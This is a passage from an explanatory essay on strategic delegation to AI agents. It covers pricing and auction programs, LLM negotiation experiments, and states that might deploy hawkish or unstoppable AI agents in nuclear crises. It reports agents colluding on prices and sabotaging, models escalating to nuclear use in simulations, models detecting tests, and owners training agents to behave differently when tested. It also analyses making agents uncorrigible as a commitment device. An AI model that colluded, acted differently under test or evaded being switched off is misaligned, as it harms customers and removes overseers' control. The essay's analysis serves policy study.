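The owner is still tempted to change the instruction later. Once firm 2 has cut its output to 1/8, she could enter the true cost, and her program would reduce its output to 3/16 and earn an eighth more. But the extra profit would last only until firm 2's program adjusted. Firm 2 would then expand again until both firms were back to earning 1/36. A hidden instruction can therefore work as a commitment in markets where the same programs meet thousands of times, such as online advertising, but not in a one-time negotiation over a single contract.

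The result also depends on the programs being no-regret learners, which respond to what a rival has been doing but ignore how the rival will respond to them. An agent that could foresee the rival's response would produce 1/4 if given the true cost. If its owner still entered a cost of 3/8, it would produce 3/8, and the firm would earn 3/128, about 16 per cent less than if both firms used simple programs and gave them the true cost. An owner with a capable agent should therefore give it the true cost and let it decide how much to produce. Two such agents could still leave both firms worse off. If each produced 1/4, expecting the other to cut back, the price would fall to 1/2 and neither firm would make any money.

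### Auctions, and two reasons to misreport

In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan find that the usual advice for auctions is reversed when people use no-regret programs to bid for them. People normally do best to bid what the item is worth to them in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the next-highest bid, and to bid less in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. With no-regret programs, users should report their true value to the program in a first-price auction and may gain by misreporting it in a second-price one.

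Suppose two advertisers value a slot at 10 and 6, and each uses a program that learns how to bid in a first-price auction. The second advertiser would lose money by winning with a bid above 6, so the first one's program learns to bid just over 6, whether its owner has entered a value of 10 or 8. The first advertiser therefore can't lower the price by understating its value, and it loses the slot if it understates it too much.

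In a second-price auction, once the other program wins regularly, the second advertiser's program gets nothing whatever it bids. It therefore never learns to bid its full 6, and the winner pays less than 6 on average. The second advertiser may then do better by entering 12 instead, because his program becomes the regular winner and the other program's bids stay low.

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* shows that the direction depends on the program as well as the auction. A simpler program might bid exactly the value its user enters, against a rival bid that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. In a first-price auction, a user who values the item at 200 would earn nothing by entering 200, since she would pay 200 whenever she won. By entering 100, she would win a third of the time and earn 33 on average. In a second-price auction she should enter 200, so the usual advice for both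 auctions holds for this program.

The paper derives from such cases the general rule that a user gains by misreporting only if a false report would lead the program to a better action than the truth would. Users should therefore report truthfully to a program that already picks the best action available to it.

This rule holds the rivals' behaviour fixed, so it leaves out the motive for strategic delegation. In the quantity example, each honest program is already the best reply to the other, so by this rule neither owner can gain. The extra profit at 1/32 comes entirely from firm 2's cut in output. A user who exaggerates to an AI agent may therefore only be correcting a badly designed agent, and someone observing the exaggeration can't tell whether the motive is correction or strategic delegation.

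### Telling a language model to bargain hard

Language models take instructions in ordinary words, so a customer can ask for an aggressive agent without misstating anything. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such instructions with real goods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then traded on Slack without human help.

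Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People represented by Opus, the stronger model, got better deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Haiku didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as equally fair.

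Aggressive instructions brought no clear gain. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was around $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for the same paid 56 cents more, a difference that chance could easily explain.

That is weaker evidence against aggression than it sounds. A rough calculation from Anthropic's figures suggests that the true effect on buyers could be anywhere from saving about $3 to paying about $4.50 more, so hard bargaining may have saved them as much as the stronger model did. Participants also chose their own tactics, and those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways. A high asking price is itself an aggressive instruction, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect of tough instructions,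 although people with more valuable things to sell would also ask for more.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) addressed self-selection. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and their agents traded the books after a short chat about what each person liked to read. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again the model mattered more than the instructions. The agents' main weakness was that they had too little information about what their owners wanted, and making them more aggressive would not fix that.

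Larger contests also provide little evidence that aggressive agents do better. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warmer agents got better outcomes, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. A warm agent can still refuse to lower its price, though. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes new Yale research on which of five leading models does best when two of them bargain, but Yale's announcement didn't name the models or the winner.

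A gain from a more capable agent isn't strategic delegation, because the agent has the same goals as its owner and just bargains better. The aggressive instructions in Project Deal didn't properly test strategic delegation either, because they were in each agent's own prompt. The other side could see a low offer but not the instruction behind it, so a seller's agent had no more reason to give way to a buyer's agent ordered to hold out than to one that was only hoping for a low price.

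### Instructions the other side knows

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, come much closer to testing a visible mandate. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over how much a buyer would order from a supplier and what it would pay. In the prompts, they told both agents how much each side lost with every round of delay. These announced levels of patience explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experimental conditions produced in how the two sides split the gains.

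An owner can write any level of patience into her agent's prompt, regardless of how much delay would cost her business.

Ariel Rubinstein's standard 1982 theory of bargaining by alternating offers shows why an owner might want an agent more patient than she is. If both agents act as if each round of delay shrinks the gains by 10 per cent, the side that makes the first offer gets 53 per cent of them. If that side's owner has her agent act as if the loss were 5 per cent, and the other side knows this, she gets 69 per cent. If both owners do this, the split is almost even again.

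In that theory the agents agree at once, so the owner loses nothing by exaggerating. Liang and Xu's agents took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and the delay destroyed between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains. If the patient agent in the example needed two extra rounds to win its 69 per cent, an owner who really loses 10 per cent a round would be left with the equivalent of 56 per cent, only slightly more than the 53 per cent she could have had immediately. Liang and Xu found that the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

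These results show that the split depends on an agent's mandate when both sides know it. But a patient agent may also get better terms just by refusing early offers, even from a rival who knows nothing about its prompt. To find out how much of the effect comes from the rival's knowledge, an experimenter would have to repeat the negotiations with the agent's patience hidden, much as Poulsen and Roos hid whether a bargainer had looked at the other's demand.

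A supplier might get some of the same information from the name of the model. When two copies of a model bargained, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen. Against other companies' models, Qwen's strongest version kept only 27 per cent as a seller. The reason for choosing a delegate matters less here than in the argument about secret contracts, because a supplier who knows how a model usually bargains can predict its behaviour even if the buyer chose it for its price. But the buyer's prompt, which the supplier can't see, can override much of that tendency.

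The agent must also keep to its mandate. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, though the strongest never did. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. A seller who has dealt with such an agent before will keep pushing for a higher price, however firm the published limit is.

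In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) asks what the two sides would need to prove to each other. Suppose both owners tell their agents to split the gains evenly, and the product costs nothing to supply. The seller's agent estimates that the buyer values the product at 100 and asks for 50. The buyer's agent puts the value at 80 and will pay no more than 40. They don't trade, although both follow the same fair rule. Proof that the seller's agent follows the rule wouldn't help, because the agents disagree about the value.

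A buyer who suspects overcharging needs proof of the rule. In Xie's model, verification can restore trade and lead both owners to soften their instructions, provided it covers the point in dispute. So an owner who could prove her agent's mandate might profit more from proving restraint than toughness. But sellers may provide too little verification, because part of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer have to check.

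### Pricing agents that soften competition

When firms compete on price, the advice for learning programs should reverse, as it did for managers. In the earlier price example, both owners could tell their programs that a unit costs 23.64 instead of 20. If the programs settled at the equilibrium for those costs, the firms would earn as much as they did with soft managers, and customers would pay more than if the programs had used the true cost.

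A fast pricing agent can have this effect even when its owner tells it the truth. Suppose firm 2's program responds at once to any price change, while firm 1 sets its price once a week. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will match part of any cut or rise, so it charges more than it otherwise would. As when only firm 1 had a soft manager, both firms earn more and firm 2 gains most. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay make a similar argument about online retailers that update their prices at different speeds. Firm 2 gains a commitment without choosing an agent with different goals, because firm 1 can see from firm 2's past prices how the program reacts.

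Agents may also learn to collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing algorithms in simulated markets learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish undercutting, without being instructed to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion, as well as sabotage, in experiments with groups of agents built on Claude, a language model. *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (Knudsen, 2026) describes the collusion as cooperation on prices.

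An owner whose agent colludes has no reason to make it more aggressive, because that would start a price war and end the high prices. She also has little reason to give it softer goals, since agents that each want only their own firm's profit are already keeping prices high. Similarly, in Potters and Yang's experiment, people with neutral or aggressive contracts cooperated more than those contracts implied. A regulator who inspects only the agents' instructions might therefore miss the collusion.

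### Limits that developers set

A firm that rents an agent from an AI company can't always make it as aggressive as it likes. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents into negotiations. A lawyer's duties limit what a client can ask for, and a developer could build similar limits into an agent.

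How well a limit works depends on where the developer puts it. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* proves that if a limit pulls an honest user's result away from the best one available, and a different report could still get that best result, users have a reason to exaggerate. If a filter tones down the agent's chosen action, users can get round it by asking for more. If the agent instead chooses the best action the developer allows, users have no reason to exaggerate, but they can't get some results.

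*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* tested the filter on 25 language models, which bid for a client in a first-price auction. The filter left bids up to 40 unchanged and removed 60 per cent of any amount above 40. For a client with a value of 200, a good agent bids 100, which the filter cuts to 64. The client can restore the bid of 100 by claiming a value of 380. Clients could gain from such exaggeration with every model. The experimenter invented the filter, so the test shows how users could get round a limit of this kind, but not how easily they can get round developers' actual limits.

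Firms may welcome a limit on their own programs if it holds. In Kolumbus and Nisan's quantity example, suppose a developer prevents its customers' programs from acting as if a unit cost less than 0.45. Profits in the table are scaled so that each firm would earn 100 with honest programs.

| | Firm 2's agent has the limit | Firm 2's agent has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's agent has the limit | 88 each | Firm 1 earns 66, firm 2 earns 91 |
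| Firm 1's agent has no limit | Firm 1 earns 91, firm 2 earns 66 | 72 each |

Both firms do better if every agent has the limit than if none does, but each would rather use an agent without it, whatever its rival uses. This prisoner's dilemma between owners also affects developers, because a developer that restrains its agents alone will lose customers to one that doesn't. Firms might therefore welcome a rule that binds all developers, although their own customers would pay higher prices.

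Developers face no such pressure where firms compete on price. If a limit made firm 1's agent as soft as the best soft manager, and firm 2's agent had no limit, firm 1 would still earn slightly more than with an ordinary agent, so it would have no reason to look for a more aggressive one. Shoppers would have grounds for complaint, because they would pay higher prices.

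## Would states gain from AI agents that are more hawkish or cannot be overruled?

A government that wants its AI agent to frighten a rival could give the agent a more hawkish objective, or make it less corrigible, so that nobody can overrule it or switch it off. Making the agent less corrigible can matter more, because an agent that the government can stop is only as committed as the government itself.

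In the island crisis, a rival yielded to a general who hated backing down. Suppose the government sends a hawkish AI agent instead, and everyone knows it has an off switch. The rival stands firm. The government now faces a war that would leave it 100 worse off, so it switches the agent off and loses the island.

| | The government can stop the agent | The government cannot stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
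| The agent has the government's goals | The agent yields to a firm rival | The agent yields to a firm rival |
| The agent is a hawk, or has a fixed order to stand firm | The government stops the agent and yields | The agent stands firm, so a rival who knows this yields |

Like the agent of Schelling's house buyer, an AI agent can give a state a commitment advantage without having different goals if it has a fixed order that nobody can change in time. A hawkish objective doesn't provide that advantage if the state can still switch the agent off.

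The same is true of firms. In Vickers's example, a monopolist earns 10 alone, 5 if it shares the market with a newcomer and 2 in a price war. An AI agent ordered to start a price war with any newcomer would deter nobody if the owners could switch it off and share the market instead.

### From the Doomsday Machine to the dead hand

In *Not Look or Be Too Dangerous*, an extract from his book *On Thermonuclear War*, the RAND Corporation strategist Herman Kahn (1960) imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer linked to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. It would set them off if anyone attacked the United States, and nobody could stop it. Kahn was mocking the common view that any nuclear war would be total and automatic. He granted that the machine would give deterrence the best chance of working, but rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and leave no chance for anyone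 to intervene. The Hudson Institute lists "controllable" among the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent.

Schelling didn't want automatic retaliation either. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960), he argued for forces that can survive an attack and so "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

The Soviet Union built a less extreme system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe in *Delegating Destruction* as semi-autonomous. If a nuclear attack had cut off the country's leaders, the system would have passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a person would still have made the final decision. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could not work as a commitment. It may still have been useful, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason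 to launch on a doubtful warning. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, a Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had been improved.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, proposed a US version in 2019. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they argue that new weapons leave leaders too little time to detect an attack and decide what to do. They suggest an automated response based on AI, with "predetermined response decisions" (quoted in *Strangelove redux*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). They repeated the proposal in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, in March 2024.

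A reply in War on the Rocks called such a system "a recipe for disaster". Another, from the think tank CSIS, accepted that Lowther and McGiffin might be right about the shortage of time but argued that they underestimated the risk of AI causing a catastrophe by mistake.

Their argument is strongest for a state with few weapons, little warning time and leaders who might die in the first minutes of a war. An enemy might hope to destroy such a state before it could strike back, and automatic retaliation would remove that hope. The United States has less to gain because it can already retaliate from its missile submarines after a surprise attack.

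Even the weaker state gains from the system only if it prevents more wars than it starts. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 and automation would halve it. If an accidental launch would be as bad as an attack, the state gains only if the yearly chance of an accidental launch is below 1 in 2,000.

### The cost of mistakes

In the island crisis, compromise was worth 5 to each state, victory 10 and war −100. Suppose a state can have the compromise for certain, or can send an agent that it cannot recall. The agent wins the island unless it makes an error that starts a war. If the chance of such an error is e, the agent is worth

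10(1 − e) − 100e = 10 − 110e.

This is more than 5 only if e is below 1 in 22. The limit depends heavily on the stakes.

| Compromise | Victory | Disaster | The chance of disaster must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | −100 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 10 | −100 | 1 in 22 |
| 5 | 6 | −100 | 1 in 106 |
| 5 | 10 | −1,000 | 1 in 202 |
| 5 | 10 | −10,000 | 1 in 2,002 |

The limit covers every way disaster could happen, including a rival who doesn't believe in the agent or has an agent of its own. If there is a 4 per cent chance that the rival stands firm, the chance of error has to be below about 1 in 176 instead of 1 in 22. The limit also covers the agent's whole time in service. If the agent guards the island for ten years, its yearly chance of error must be below about 1 in 215.

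Engineers would struggle to show that an agent meets these limits. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of error is below 1 in 202, they would need about 600 realistic trials without a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is very little real data on nuclear war for training such systems.

The best reply to the calculation is that people make mistakes too. Suppose human leaders who seek the compromise have a 1 per cent chance of stumbling into war. The state could then accept an agent with a 5.5 per cent chance of error if the loss from war is 100, or 1.5 per cent if it is 1,000. When the stakes are very high, the agent has to be nearly as reliable as the people it replaces. But an agent more reliable than people would be worth having even with an off switch, so its reliability isn't a reason to remove the switch.

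If nobody can overrule an AI agent, a person who notices an error cannot stop the agent from acting on it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. As Michael Depp and Paul Scharre recounted in War on the Rocks in 2024, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found the number of missiles suspiciously low and saw that radar had not detected them. He correctly reported a malfunction.

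Firms can usually tolerate more errors than states. If an error only starts a price war, Vickers's monopolist does better with an agent it cannot stop as long as the chance of error is below 5 in 8. If an error could cost the firm 100, for instance by bankrupting it, the limit is again 1 in 22. Losses can grow quickly in automated trading. In the "flash crash" of 2010, shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes, though the market recovered.

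### A switch that sometimes fails

A state may not have to give up control completely. In the island crisis, the rival gets 10 by standing firm if the government stops its agent, and −100 if the government doesn't. So the rival should stand firm only if it thinks the chance that the government won't stop the agent is below 1 in 11.

Suppose everyone knows that the off switch fails one time in ten. The rival then gets −1 on average from standing firm, so it yields. The state can still use the switch to prevent nine in ten accidental wars. Even if the state lost the island whenever it used the switch, the agent would be worth sending as long as the chance of error was below 1 in 4. This is a version of what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance".

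But the government would like to repair the switch secretly. A rival that thinks the switch works 95 per cent of the time will stand firm, leaving the government with a 5 per cent chance of a war it cannot stop.

Lohmann's solution for central banks, an override that carries a penalty for the government, works poorly here. The threat would be believable only if the penalty for stopping the agent were greater than the 100 the government would lose in a war. But if the penalty were above 110, the government wouldn't stop the agent after a false alarm either.

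### Do automated threats frighten people?

Lowther and McGiffin want to use automation to deter a nuclear attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that an aggressor could use it too, by invading a neighbour and threatening automatic nuclear strikes on anyone who helps the victim. Such a threat is hard to believe if leaders would have to carry it out themselves, because doing so would invite their own destruction. That risk wouldn't stop a computer unless somebody programmed it to take the risk into account.

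Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with survey experiments about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Russia threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version President Putin makes the final decision on whether to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically.

Among 800 members of the British public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by 12.3 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. But automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points.

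The effect was weaker in harder tests. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports a second public survey that dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was not statistically significant. Among 117 British members of parliament, automation made no clear difference to credibility. They put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 per cent whether or not the threat was automated, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line if it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less certain of their estimates for a machine, or thought backing down from one would be easier to justify.

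All the respondents who read about the automated threat were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Those in the first survey were also told that the system was switched on. The experiments therefore show how people might react to a commitment they believe in, but not whether a state could make them believe it.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

If the rival also delegates to an AI agent, it matters whether that agent backs down. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most language models escalated in war games between invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Another early study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

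Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% of games | 64% of games |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

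The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict came faster when both sides found each other highly credible. These results weaken the case that a state can win by delegating to a hawkish agent.

Two of the three all-out wars happened because the simulation included random accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. In both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action, so a small error was enough to cause all-out war.

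A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 151 scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Each answer was a single choice from a list, whereas Payne's models fought a long contest that one side would win, so a model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike in a single answer may still escalate to one over a series of decisions.

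The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary, and a government could use one that allows less variation. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent).

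Newer models now outperform the ones in both studies, and a military system would have its own training and instructions. The results are therefore better evidence about the dangers of using a general-purpose model than about how a purpose-built agent would behave.

### What a rival could check

A rival would need to know both the agent's objective and that nobody can stop the agent. Its past behaviour may reveal little about its objective. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of games. With a deadline, it used them in every game. In one of these games, Gemini mentioned its opponent's usual restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

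Formal tests have the same weakness. Some models can detect when someone is testing them, and an owner could deliberately train an agent to act hawkishly in tests but give way in a real crisis.

To prove that the threat is real, the owner could let the rival inspect the agent's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. But researchers cannot yet reliably determine an agent's objective from its weights. A rival with a copy could also run the agent in thousands of simulated crises and might find a situation in which it yields, which would weaken the threat.

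Even a perfect inspection would be out of date after the next software update. The two states could record a digital fingerprint of the agent's weights, which would reveal any later change to the file. But the fingerprint wouldn't show that this file controls the weapons, or that no other program can overrule it. The owner might also secretly retrain a copy and swap it in during the crisis. Blocking all updates would make the commitment firmer, but it would also prevent engineers from fixing errors and security holes.

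Proving that no off switch exists is even harder. Every owner has a reason to keep a hidden one, because it preserves the effect on the rival and removes most of the danger. A rival who understands this should suspect a switch, just as firm 2 suspected that firm 1 had dropped its secret sales bonus. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could demonstrate its system, announce it publicly or tell the rival in private. But demonstrating that the machine can launch does not show that its owner cannot stop it.

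However, yielding may still be the rival's best choice even if it doubts that the agent is beyond its owner's control. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war, the rival should yield unless it is more than 99 per cent sure that the owner can and will stop the agent. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise argue that a claim to have such a system can work if it has only some chance of being true. A bluff could therefore work too, which gives a state reason to claim that it has no off switch while keeping one.

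Firms can learn how each other's pricing programs respond by competing week after week, but a state cannot demonstrate its willingness to fight a nuclear war through repeated interaction.

### Races to commit

If the first side to commit gains an advantage, each side has a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger for advanced AI systems in his 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem*. An agent that takes time to think may find that its rival has already committed, so both may commit before they understand the consequences.

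Jesse Clifton's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* raises the more hopeful possibility that AI systems that can verify each other's commitments might make believable promises as well as threats. A state could then prove that its agent would stop after winning the island, a promise that rivals do not believe from a madman. Safe Pareto improvements would also become easier to arrange. But all of this depends on verification, which is very difficult today.

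### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said publicly in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz, writing seven months earlier, said that Russia had made no such pledge. The two may have applied different standards, since "in some form" covers much weaker statements than a formal commitment. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* reports that an American-led declaration on military AI also included a recommendation to keep humans involved in all nuclear decisions.

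These statements leave a lot of room for AI. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that the United States is modernising its nuclear command system. A president who has only minutes to decide and sees a confident AI assessment may have the final word but little real control. Depp and Scharre therefore argued that having humans in the loop isn't enough. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into practical safeguards.

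Agreements to keep control of AI agents would suit states that fear a race to commit, but inspectors would have to confirm that an off switch exists and that nobody will disconnect it in a crisis. Showing that a switch works is easier than proving there isn't one, so their task should be somewhat easier than that of a rival checking a state's claim to have given up control.
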